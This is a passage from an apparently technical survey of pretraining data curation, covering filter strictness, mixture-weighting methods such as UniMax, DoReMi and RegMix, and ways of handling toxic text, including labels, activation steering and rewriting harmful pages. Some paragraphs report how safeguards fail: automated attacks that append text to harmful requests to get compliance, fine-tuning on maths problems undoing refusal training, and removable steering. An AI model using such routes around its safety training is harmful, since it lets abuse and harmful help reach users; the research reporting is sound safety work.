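A narrow selection has the best chance of beating a broad one when the run is short compared with the amount of text that passes the filter. FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens are enough for any of the experiments above, but a run as long as Llama 3.1's would read them 12 times. Those 12 passes would be worth about 11.5 trillion fresh tokens under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. The unfiltered FineWeb corpus could supply nearly the whole run in one pass, so each FineWeb-Edu token would have to be worth about 1.4 ordinary FineWeb tokens for the filtered run to match the unfiltered one. That is possible, so repetition alone doesn't rule out a strict filter even at this length. A filter that kept a tenth as much text would require 120 passes, far more than the formula can reliably describe.

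Model size also affects how strict the filter should be. In the scaling formula, a larger N reduces the error from model size but not the error from limited text. Additional distinct text should therefore matter more for a large model than for the 800-million-parameter models that did well on a tenth of C4. None of the experiments in this section varied the filter's strictness for models with more than 8 billion parameters, so a developer of a much larger model has to extrapolate.

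The tests also favour certain kinds of selection. CuraWeb scores text for knowledge, educational value and reasoning, and its lead came mainly from tests of academic knowledge and mathematics. The Armenian news corpus did best on news. As with the quality classifiers, part of the gain may come from choosing text that resembles the test.

When a language has little text to begin with, strict filtering leaves too little for training much sooner. The developers of Jais 2 had previously rejected Arabic documents for even small amounts of noise, such as leftover page code. For the new models, they removed only documents that were mostly noise and cleaned the others. This gave them 624 billion Arabic tokens, including some smaller curated collections. Someone training an English model could discard the same kind of slightly messy pages and still have trillions of tokens.

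## Setting how often each source is sampled

After filtering, a developer has sources of very different sizes and must set their mixture weights, which also determine how often the model sees each document. If source i holds N_i tokens and has weight w_i, a run of T tokens goes through it this many times:

epochs = w_i × T / N_i

Suppose a run lasts 1 trillion tokens and a curated source holds 50 billion. At a weight of 10%, the source supplies 100 billion tokens, which is two epochs. At 40%, it supplies 400 billion, or eight epochs. A developer who wants no more than k epochs can rearrange the formula:

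w_i ≤ k × N_i / T

A limit of four epochs caps this source's weight at 20%. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) built such a limit into the method they used to choose weights for Olmo 3, an open language model from AI2. None of the six earlier methods in their comparison limited repetition.

The best limit on passes varies between sources, and a small source in a broad mixture can be repeated many times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) combined plentiful English text with two small sources, Wikipedia and a collection of research papers. Training on Wikipedia 35 times and the papers 17 times gave a lower average error than the best mixture that weighted the two sources in proportion to their sizes. Near the optimum, small changes in the number of passes made little difference. The aim was to predict text like the small sources, so a developer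 who cares more about other text might prefer fewer passes.

### Weights set by rule

The simplest way to choose weights is to calculate them from the sizes of the sources. Developers of multilingual models often use a rule called temperature sampling. If p_i is a language's share of the available text, its weight is

w_i = p_i^s / (p_1^s + p_2^s + … + p_n^s)

The exponent s ranges from 0, which gives all languages equal weight, to 1, which keeps each language's natural share. Researchers usually write s as 1/τ and call τ the temperature. Google's mT5 model used a temperature of 3.33, or an exponent of 0.3.

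*UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) explains how this rule can repeat text from small languages too often. The multilingual web corpus mC4 has about 92,000 times as much English text as Yoruba. With an exponent of 0.3, the model is trained on only about 31 times as much English as Yoruba, so it sees each Yoruba document about 3,000 times as often as each English one. In a run of a trillion tokens, it goes through the text in the smallest languages more than 100 times.

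Their alternative, UniMax, divides the training run equally among languages but limits the number of passes over each language's text. It starts with the smallest language. If an equal share would exceed that language's limit, UniMax gives it the maximum number of passes and divides the remaining tokens equally among the other languages. It then does the same for the next smallest. The table applies three rules to an invented run of 100 billion tokens.

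| Text available | Natural shares | Exponent of 0.3 | UniMax, at most 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 0.2% (0.2 passes) | 11% (11 passes) | 4% (4 passes) |
| 10 billion tokens | 2% (0.2 passes) | 21% (2.1 passes) | 40% (4 passes) |
| 500 billion tokens | 98% (0.2 passes) | 68% (0.14 passes) | 56% (0.11 passes) |

In Chung and colleagues' experiments, the harm from heavy repetition grew with model size. The smallest of three models did not obviously get worse on new Yoruba text as training went on, but the largest clearly did. Tests on small models can therefore miss the problem.

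All these rules set a source's sampling rate only by how much text it has. They don't account for quality, and they depend on correct language labels. An audit that Chung and colleagues cite found that only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and the rest were not language at all. Raising Marathi's weight would have raised the weight of these errors too. Chung and colleagues therefore required more confident labels, which removed 6% of all documents but 86% of those labelled as Welsh.

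### DoReMi and the worst-served source

Weights can also depend on how well a model is learning each source. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used two small models to set the weights for a large one. They first trained a reference model with ordinary weights. They then trained a second model of the same size and repeatedly compared its error on each source with the reference model's error. The difference is called the excess loss. The procedure aims for

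min over models, max over weights: w_1 × (L_1 − R_1) + … + w_n × (L_n − R_n)

Here L_i is the second model's loss on source i, and R_i is the reference model's. The sum is largest when all the weight is on the source with the greatest excess loss, L_i − R_i, so lowering this maximum means improving the second model on that source.

The weights change gradually. At each step, the software multiplies a source's weight by e raised to the power of its excess loss, then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. If two sources start at 50% each and have excess losses of 0.1 and 0.3, their weights become 45% and 55%. Xie and colleagues average the weights over the whole run and use the averages to train the large model.

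The reference model is needed because some text is hard for any model to predict. A list of random passwords would always have a high error, so a method based only on error would keep giving it more weight. The list's excess loss stays low because the reference model can't predict the passwords either.

DoReMi, a method designed to protect the worst-served source, used small models of 280 million parameters to reweight The Pile. It moved weight from specialised collections to the broad web, raising general web text from 11% to 61% and cutting research papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. The starting shares come from the team's own token counts and differ from The Pile's published shares. A model with 8 billion parameters trained with the new weights predicted all 22 sources better than one trained with the default weights, including the sources whose weights had fallen, and its average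 accuracy on five tests was 6.5 points higher. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text takes few examples to learn and very unpredictable text offers little to learn, so a model can do without much of either.

However, the weights are not very stable. When the team used small models with 1 billion parameters, DoReMi favoured web pages linked from Reddit instead of the general crawl. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), who were promoting a rival method, found in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* that the weights swung widely throughout training.

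In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) compared DoReMi with simpler rules on models with 8 billion parameters. The average English score was 67.1 for UniMax with a limit of one pass, 65.9 for weights set by hand and 65.6 for DoReMi. For code, DoReMi put more than 80% of the weight on one of 43 programming languages, so they did not train a model with those weights. The differences in English are modest, but they give little reason to prefer DoReMi, the more complicated method.

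DoReMi also protects a source only from being predicted worse than the reference model predicts it. If the reference model was trained on too little of a dialect to predict it well, the second model can predict the dialect just as badly without any excess loss, so DoReMi won't raise the dialect's weight.

### Fitting a formula to many small runs

A third approach is to try many mixtures on small models and predict which would work best. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained 512 models, each with about 1 million parameters, on different random mixtures of 17 sources from The Pile. They measured each model's error on web text and fitted a formula to the results. The simplest version was

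predicted error = a_0 + a_1 × w_1 + … + a_17 × w_17

A source with a negative coefficient reduces the error. The researchers then used the fitted formula to compare many possible mixtures, averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted errors, and trained a large model on that average. Training all 512 small models took about 2% of the computation needed to train one model with 1 billion parameters.

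The weakness of this formula is that each extra percentage point of a source has the same effect, so the lowest predicted error comes from using only the best source. Liu and colleagues got more accurate predictions from a method that combines many decision trees and can represent interactions between sources.

Other researchers use a curve known as a data mixing law. Chen and colleagues' version predicts the error on each test as

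error = c + e^(a_1 × w_1 + … + a_n × w_n)

The constant c is the error that no mixture can remove. Suppose c is 0.5, code has a coefficient of −2 and every other source has a coefficient of 0. Raising code from 0% to 10% of the mixture cuts the error from 1.50 to 1.32, but raising code from 50% to 60% cuts the error only from 0.87 to 0.80. Because adding code helps less as its share grows, some of the mixture can go to other sources that help with other tests.

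Chen and colleagues fitted such a curve for each of 52 tests and looked for the mixture with the lowest average error. They found that the number of small runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources, and they recommend at least three runs per source plus three more, or 75 runs for 24 topics. They got better results when they also penalised mixtures far from the sources' natural shares, because small errors in the curves can make an extreme mixture look better than it is.

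In a larger trial with 64 groups of text, their best mixture matched the test performance of natural shares in about a third of the training steps. Marin's 200 groups of text, described earlier, go through a similar procedure. The gains can be large because models are sensitive to the mixture. Among Liu and colleagues' 64 models with 1 billion parameters, scores for the best and worst mixtures differed by 14.6 points on predicting a passage's last word, but by only 1.5 points on social reasoning.

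### Whether small runs predict large ones

RegMix depends on what Liu and colleagues call rank invariance, the idea that a mixture that beats another in a small run should also beat it in a large one. They tested this on models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 times as many tokens as the small ones. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.97, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the test used only 64 large models, and a reanalysis, *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), found greater uncertainty at that size.

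Chen and colleagues found that rankings from models with 1 million parameters had a correlation of only 0.73 with rankings from models with 1 billion, compared with about 0.9 for models with at least 15 million. They also found from RegMix's public code that its "1M" models had closer to 15 million parameters. Liu and colleagues had not counted the parameters that represent individual tokens, which probably explains the difference. Anyone who used the method with models of 1 million parameters in total would get less reliable sampling weights.

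The training settings matter as well as the size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 versions of training data that differed in their mixture, filters or deduplication. They trained small models with one fixed learning rate, which controls how far each step changes a model's internal numbers. For the larger models, they tuned the settings for each dataset, as a developer would before an expensive run. At standard learning rates, the correlation between the small and large models' rankings of the datasets was below 0.75. In one comparison, slightly raising the small model's learning rate changed which of two similar datasets performed better.

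When the researchers lowered the small models' learning rate by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, the correlation rose above 0.92. They explain that the effect of a tiny training step depends mainly on how similar the training text is to the test text, while the effect of a larger step also depends on the particular model and settings. The change adds little compute, but the experiments used larger models of at most about 1 billion parameters and trained on each document only once.

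Small training runs can overstate how much a small, useful curated source should contribute to the full run. A run of 1 billion tokens can't exhaust a source of 50 billion, so a small model gets fresh text from it at any weight, while the full run may repeat the source many times. Chen and colleagues' limit on epochs corrects part of this error, but it doesn't measure how much less useful repeated text becomes below the limit.

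Yuan and colleagues found that the sources' order of importance reversed when the amount of data grew tenfold. Curves fitted to the smaller runs also predicted the later errors poorly. These results are consistent with the crossing curves in the previous section. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) addresses this by adding model size to the formula. It reports better test scores than earlier methods on models with up to 55 billion parameters, with about 1.2 billion active per token.

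Small runs are more dependable for comparing very different mixtures. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) trained models on the mixtures that its formula predicted would be best and worst for three tests. The predicted best mixture did better on every test, at both 30 million and 150 million parameters. Choosing between two good mixtures is harder, and the fitted weights may look much more precise than they are.

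### Choosing what the weights should achieve

Even perfect predictions would not determine the right mixture, because someone still has to choose what counts as success. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) expresses the usual objective as a weighted sum of predicted errors:

v_1 × L_1(w) + v_2 × L_2(w) + … + v_n × L_n(w)

The software looks for the mixture w that minimizes the sum Σ v_i L_i(w), where L_i(w) is the predicted error on the i-th kind of test text and v_i is the importance the developer gives it. If the tests contain nothing in a dialect, its importance is zero, so the model's error on that dialect can double without changing the sum.

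Developers usually weight every kind of test text equally, but the result still depends on how they divide the text. The Pile lists abstracts of medical papers and full medical papers as separate sources, so equal weighting counts medical research twice. A dialect scattered across millions of web pages gets no weight of its own because it isn't a separate source. DoReMi avoids tuning to benchmarks, but it also depends on how the text is divided, because it can protect only the groups a developer has defined.

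Weights chosen to improve benchmark scores favor some sources more strongly. For HumanEval, a programming test, the *Domain-Aware* formula gave high weights to mathematics and code and low weights to books and encyclopedias. Chen and colleagues used 52 tests covering mathematics, code and common-sense questions. As they relaxed the limit on repetition, the weight of software development rose and that of literature fell. They infer that literature had mostly been used because more useful text was in short supply. Literature was less useful for those 52 tests, which don't include story writing.

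A hypothetical example shows how much the objective can change the outcome. A developer has text in standard English and one dialect, and tries four sampling weights for the dialect. Standard English makes up 95% of the test text.

| Weight of the dialect | Error on standard English | Error on the dialect | Average error over the test text | Error of the worse-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
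| 1% | **2.00** | 4.00 | 2.10 | 4.00 |
| 10% | 2.03 | 3.00 | **2.08** | 3.00 |
| 40% | 2.20 | 2.50 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| 60% | 2.45 | 2.40 | 2.45 | **2.45** |

A developer who minimises the average error gives the dialect a weight of 10%, while one who minimises the error of the worse-served group gives it 60%. If the two groups count equally, the best of these weights is 40%, with an average error of 2.35. If the test text contains no dialect, the developer chooses 1%, because only the error on standard English counts.

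Xie and colleagues note that minimising the average can neglect small groups. The worst-group objective can instead make results worse for most users. In the example, moving from 40% to 60% lowers the worst error by 0.05 but raises the error for most users by 0.25. With many groups, a single small and difficult one could determine most of the mixture. DoReMi's use of excess loss reduces this risk, though the 80% weight it gave one programming language shows that the problem remains.

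### Thirteen languages in 8% of the tokens

A small weight doesn't always mean poor performance, since the quality of the text matters too. Carranza, Mentzer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens in the UberWeb project, described in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*. Text in 13 languages other than English made up 5% of the first 650 billion tokens, 10% of the next 250 billion and 20% of the last 100 billion. That comes to 77.5 billion tokens, or 7.75% of the run, an average of about 6 billion per language.

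Across three multilingual tests, the models matched or outperformed several public models that had used 4 to 10 times as much computation. Languages other than English made up 12% of the training tokens for one of those public models and 20% for another. The researchers work for DatologyAI and were evaluating the company's own curation methods, so they had a commercial interest in a good result.

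Smaller experiments isolate the effect of curation better. The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one other language. Improving only the English text raised scores in the other language by an average of 3.9%, with gains in 12 of the 13 languages. Improving both halves, with methods adapted to each language, raised those scores by 16.9%. Better text in the other language also raised English scores by 1.2%. These are relative gains over the public corpora DataComp-LM and FineWeb2, which the team calls "uncurated" although their makers had already filtered them heavily.

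The experiments support the claim that better text can make up for a lower weight, but they don't show that 8% is the best weight. The researchers would have had to compare models that differed only in the weight given to multilingual text, and the public models differed from theirs in many other ways. The three tests cover academic knowledge, school science and reading comprehension, so they show little about how well a model knows local facts or how naturally it writes.

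All 13 languages also had a lot of text to select from. The smallest collection, in Hindi, held about 25 billion tokens before DatologyAI curated it. A language with only 100 million tokens would need 60 passes to supply the same 6 billion, even if every document were worth keeping.

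## Removing, keeping or labelling toxic text

Many developers delete text flagged as toxic, which gives it a mixture weight of zero. Suppose a classifier flags a forum thread in which one person insults another and a third explains why the insult is unfair. The developer can delete the whole thread, including the explanation, keep it unchanged, keep it but label it as toxic, have a language model rewrite it, or sample it more or less often than other text. The choice affects how often the finished model produces abuse and how well it recognises abuse. It also affects people whose harmless writing is often flagged by classifiers.

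### How toxicity scores work

Most of the experiments below rely on Perspective API, an online service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw trained it on forum comments that people had marked as insulting, profane, threatening or hostile to an identity group. It scores a passage from 0 to 1, and Jigsaw suggests cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.9 in its documentation, depending on the purpose.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, scored a corpus of 339 billion tokens for toxicity in pieces of 2,000 tokens. Only 4.1% of the pieces scored 0.5 or higher. The share was 18% in BookCorpus2, a collection of unpublished books, and below 1% in Wikipedia. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removed far more text at the same cut-off, 24% of C4 and 19% of The Pile. The two teams used different corpora and divided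 the text differently, and Jigsaw regularly updates the scoring service. The same cut-off can therefore remove much more text in one project than in another.

### What a model loses when toxic text is deleted

Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and The Pile, using several toxicity cut-offs. They left out C4's word list to test it separately. To measure toxic output, they gave the models prompts designed to provoke it and scored the continuations with Perspective API. To measure detection, they trained each model further on labelled examples of offensive text and tested it on new ones. The table shows average changes from the model trained on all of C4.

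| Text kept | Share of C4 | Toxic output | Detection of toxic text | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but the least toxic pages | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Scores up to 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores up to 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores up to 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores up to 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but also made the model worse at recognising toxic text. Most of that loss came from two sets of examples designed to fool classifiers. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the harder set, but by less than two points on two other, easier tests. Extra training on labelled examples did not make up for what the model had missed in pretraining.

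Filtering also leaves less text to learn from, and Longpre and colleagues suggest this might explain the drop in question answering. But removing the least toxic 8% of the corpus improved both toxicity detection and question answering, even though it also left less text. The share of toxic text therefore seems to matter independently of the amount of text. The team trained each version only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

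Developers can also increase toxic output without meaning to. A quality filter that favoured text resembling Wikipedia and books raised toxic output by about 7% to 11%, depending on how strict it was. Books score high for quality but contain plenty of profanity, sex and insults. Removing all books from The Pile lowered toxic output by 6.2% and performance at detecting toxic text by 1.3%.

Prabhumoye and colleagues found less consistent evidence that filtering harms detection. When they replaced the toxic pieces with the same amount of non-toxic text, their models got 2.5% better on average at detecting offensive language. When they deleted whole toxic documents without replacing them, detection fell by 8%. That drop is weak evidence because it comes from one small model and a filter that removed only 2.5% of documents. Their models learned the detection task from 32 examples in the prompt,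 with no further training. A mild filter may do little harm to detection if the removed text is replaced, though Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter clearly did some harm.

### Text by and about minorities

Deletion also does harm if the classifier mistakes harmless writing for abuse. C4's word list, for example, affected African American English most. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of coverage that such errors can reduce. A model might do well on text about a group, such as Wikipedia sentences about people of a given ethnic background, and still do badly on text by its members, such as tweets in their dialect. The researchers tested both and consider both necessary for fairness, though not sufficient.

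Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that reducing toxicity can make models less useful for language that minority groups use. They trace the problem to the labelled examples used to train toxicity classifiers. In these examples, the toxic label often coincides with African American English or the mention of a minority identity, so the classifiers learn to treat the dialect or the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

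Xu and colleagues also studied methods that developers apply after pretraining, such as further training on non-toxic text or changing the model's word choices as it writes. If these methods rely on the same faulty labels, they can discourage harmless dialect even when the corpus contains plenty of it. The researchers suggest better labelling and classifier training.

In its 2023 paper on Llama 2, Meta gave similar reasons for not filtering the model's corpus further. It wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and it wanted to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups from the corpus. It also argued that keeping this text let the chat version learn safe behaviour from fewer examples. This would mean that some exposure to toxic text makes a model easier to correct, an idea that researchers at Harvard later tested directly.

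### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussion, to the training text of Olmo-1B models, which are open and have about 1 billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised 4chan's share of the corpus from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

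Because the amount of C4 stayed constant, the 4chan posts could not do harm by displacing ordinary text. General ability hardly changed. In a comparison with equal numbers of training tokens, the MMLU score rose from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20% 4chan data, then fell to 31.4% with 25%.

The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic, mainly by activation steering. As a model processes text, its components produce lists of numbers called activations. For each of the model's 384 attention heads, components that combine information from different words, the team trained a simple classifier to tell toxic from harmless text using only that head's activations. Such a classifier is called a probe. It finds a direction in which the activations tend to move as text becomes more toxic. While the model writes, software pushes the activations the opposite way. In simplified form:

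h′ = h − s × v

Here h is a head's list of activations, v is the toxicity direction, s is the strength of the push, and h′ is the adjusted list. The team applied this adjustment to 30 heads at three strengths. Steering doesn't change the model's learned numbers, so the toxicity returns if someone switches the steering off.

Li and colleagues sampled 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen, which contains hostile and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts, which contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 and prediction loss on ordinary web text.

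| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
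| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering cut the 4chan model's ToxiGen score to 16.25, less than half the clean model's 36.30, and raised the loss of both models by 0.03.

Strong steering increased loss much more. The 4chan model's loss rose by 0.61, which makes the model about as uncertain as if it had 84% more equally likely tokens to choose from at each step. For the clean model, the increase was equivalent to 32% more tokens.

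The advantage is also much smaller on RealToxicityPrompts. The clean model with strong steering scored 13.33 at a loss of 2.88, while the 4chan model with medium steering scored 14.28 at 2.85. The two models were about equally toxic for about the same damage to ordinary prediction. Steering may have worked better on ToxiGen partly because Li and colleagues trained probes on ToxiGen texts.

The results of preference training are more relevant to a chat assistant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was 38.86 for the clean model, 27.45 with 10% 4chan data and 26.88 with 15%, but it rose to 29.34 with 20%. The RealToxicityPrompts score fell from 29.67 for the clean model to 13.02 with 10% 4chan data, a larger reduction than steering achieved at similar prediction losses.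 Prediction loss was slightly higher with 10% 4chan data, at 2.73 compared with 2.71 for the clean model. Training on example answers, without preferences, helped much less, lowering the ToxiGen score by under two points at any share of 4chan data.

With steering, too, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%. It increased beyond that point but stayed below the clean model's level. The researchers don't recommend 10% as a general figure. They included 25% only to make sure they found the point where more toxic text stops helping.

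### Why exposure might make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the idea that a model has to represent more concepts than it has separate dimensions in its activations. Some concepts therefore share directions. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap heavily with that of a more common concept, and steering against one also disturbs the other. The team measures this overlap, which it calls entanglement, as

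entanglement of concept i = the largest |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction of length 1, so the result is 0 for concepts at right angles and 1 for concepts on the same line. If the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.1, the same push moves them only 1 unit away from informal speech.

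The researchers first tested this in a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. When they increased the amount of training data for a rare pattern, its overlap with the others fell sharply towards the average. In the language models, probes for the version trained on 25% 4chan were about one percentage point more accurate on average than probes for the clean version, and more heads reached high accuracy.

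The difference is statistically clear but small, and it doesn't prove that better separation caused the better steering. The probe comparison used the 25% model, although steering worked best at 10%. If separation were the whole explanation, steering should keep improving as separation gets clearer, unless 4chan's other effects outweigh the benefit. A direct test would need to measure the overlap between toxicity and other concepts in the language models, which is harder than in a tiny model with a known set of patterns.

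The experiment has other limits. The models were small and trained on little text, and two training runs per mixture give only a rough idea of chance variation. All the toxic text came from one forum, with its own slang, politics and conversational style. Adding the same amount of harmless forum discussion instead would help show how much of the effect came from toxicity and how much from the style. The models' output was scored only with Perspective API, so any abuse it misses would be counted as non-toxic.

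Li and colleagues also tried an automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. With strong steering, the attack succeeded in 46% of cases against the clean model and 38.5% against the model trained on 10% 4chan data. The test used only 200 requests, so the difference could be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models.

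### Labels in the training text

Labelling keeps toxic text but gives the model a way to distinguish it from the rest. If a share t of the corpus is toxic, a model trained without labels learns a blend:

p(text) = t × p(text | toxic) + (1 − t) × p(text | not toxic)

Deleting the text that a classifier flags as toxic means the model learns only from text the classifier considers harmless. If the developer labels the text instead, the model can learn from both kinds, and the developer can put the "not toxic" label in a prompt to get text like that given the label in training.

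Prabhumoye and colleagues tried two kinds of label. One method, MEDA, puts a score such as "toxicity: 0.1" before a piece of text. The other, INST, uses a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." They classed pieces that scored at least 0.5 as toxic and pieces below 0.1 as non-toxic, and left everything in between unlabelled. With INST, they labelled 90% of the pieces in each group. About 65% of all the text therefore remained unlabelled, which helped the models learn to handle text without labels.

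The team gave each prompt to a model 25 times and measured the probability that at least one of the short continuations was toxic. With the non-toxic label in the prompt, INST reduced this probability by 61% on average, and MEDA by 54%. Filtering with replacement text reduced it by 17%. Accuracy on five standard language tests didn't fall. In a larger model with 8.3 billion parameters, INST reduced the probability by 69.5%, compared with 19.6% for filtering. Training on labelled text had little effect unless the prompt also included the label.

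Li and colleagues got weaker results when they tested the two methods as baselines for their own. INST cut the average score on ToxiGen from 41.40 to 18.99, but on RealToxicityPrompts only from 31.15 to 30.09. These averages are not directly comparable with the chance of getting at least one toxic continuation in 25. C4 also probably contains less toxic text than the NVIDIA team's mixture did, so the model had fewer examples from which to learn what the toxic label meant.

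An earlier method, conditional training, is similar. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) marked training text as good or bad according to a score, then prompted the trained model to produce the good kind. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Pretraining* that, in models with roughly 100 million parameters, this led to lower toxicity than ordinary pretraining followed by corrective training.

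Labels have weaknesses that deletion avoids. Anyone who can write the whole prompt can use the toxic label to request abuse, as Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge. A company can add the right label to every prompt in its own chat service, but not in a model that people download.

The labels also include the classifier's mistakes. If it marks harmless posts in a dialect as toxic, the model may learn to avoid that dialect when prompted for non-toxic text. But the posts stay in the corpus, so the model can still learn the dialect from them, which it couldn't do if they were deleted.

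### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini and colleagues went further and had a language model rewrite harmful text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Two classifiers rated each web page from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the team used the higher score. This catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless pages.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to keep the facts and explain the harm. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The team then turned these conversations into short moral lessons.

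Rewriting on this scale takes a lot of computation. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two calculations per parameter, and training on a token takes about six. Producing the project's 100 billion rewritten tokens with the Llama model would therefore take about a quarter as much computation as training the 1.7-billion-parameter model, not counting the computation needed to read the original pages. The team published the text, so other developers can reuse it.

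The team then trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and all of them almost always refused such requests. But after further training on the harmless school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the models differed widely in how often they refused.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
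| With rewritten pages and refusals | 25.1% |
| With rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of these, with warning tags | about 8% |

For the last row, the researchers inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe training text. As the model writes an answer, software compares several possible continuations and discards the half that the model is most likely to follow with the tag. This resembles INST, but uses the model's own estimate of harm instead of a label in the prompt. When the researchers added the tags only after pretraining, the model still answered about 30% of the requests.

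Training only on the safest text made the model answer more harmful requests, while Longpre and colleagues' filter made models less toxic. These results are compatible because the tests measure different behaviour, so a developer could improve one result while worsening the other. A polite explanation of how to commit fraud gets a lower toxicity score than an unprovoked insult, but only the explanation answers a harmful request.

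The table doesn't show that the moral explanations themselves made the difference, because each step also added more machine-written text, some of it similar in form to the refusals in the safety test. An equal amount of rewritten text on harmless subjects would have been a useful comparison. Maini and colleagues also did not test whether their models recognise abuse or handle minority dialects. A parent's gentle account of racism teaches a model facts about it, but may not prepare the model to recognise a racist post written in forum slang.

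### When to introduce rewritten text

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), including some members of the same team, tested whether timing matters. They added the rewritten pages, refusals and tags at the start of training, after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, or never. Until then, they used only the safest text.

With ordinary text generation, models were safest straight after pretraining if the change came at 20% or 60%. Models trained only on safe text were the least safe. After the further training on mathematics, a start at 20% worked best. But when software used the warning tags to choose between continuations, including the tags from the beginning was usually better, perhaps because the model then had longer to learn what they meant. However, models that started at 20% or 60% were better at resisting an automated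 search for wording that defeats the safeguards, even with the tags in use.

Leaving out harmful pages also seemed to reduce the model's factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, models scored 12.7% when the rewritten text was present throughout and 6.0% when it never appeared. This fits the idea that rewriting preserves information that deletion loses, though the average over seven tests fell only from 37.2% to 36.1%.

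An earlier start also means more rewritten text in total, so the study can't fully separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues respond that more of this text did not consistently make models safer. Their range of results for ordinary generation comes from sampling answers five times, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if the model were trained again.

Sam and colleagues' finding that models trained only on safe text were the least safe supports Maini and colleagues' result, but the two studies share researchers, data and a model design, so it is not an independent replication. It also doesn't replicate the 4chan experiment, because Sam and colleagues added rewritten text and refusals instead of large amounts of raw abuse, and measured answers to harmful requests instead of toxic language.

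### Matching the treatment to the use

The case for keeping toxic text is fairly strong for a model that moderates online discussion, because it has to recognise abuse in its original form. Longpre and colleagues recommend giving toxic text more weight for this purpose. The developer can use the model only to sort other people's posts, so its own toxic output matters little.

Toxic output matters much more if a developer releases a base model for others to use directly. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, strict filtering halved toxic output but also lowered accuracy somewhat. Adding 4chan data makes a base model's output more toxic, and the benefit depends on someone correcting the model afterwards. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the steering, and further training might undo DPO, as the mathematics problems undid other safety training. Li and colleagues did not test whether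 their models stayed less toxic after such training.

A company that runs its own assistant can apply corrections and labels every time, so it has more reason to keep toxic text. It may not need to add much, though. The 4chan experiment started from C4, whose makers had removed much of its toxic text, so a developer with a less filtered corpus may already have enough for the model to learn the concept of toxicity. These findings concern insults and hatred, and may not apply to text about misbehaving AI or to dangerous technical knowledge, which a developer may want the model to lack altogether.

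## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the corpus

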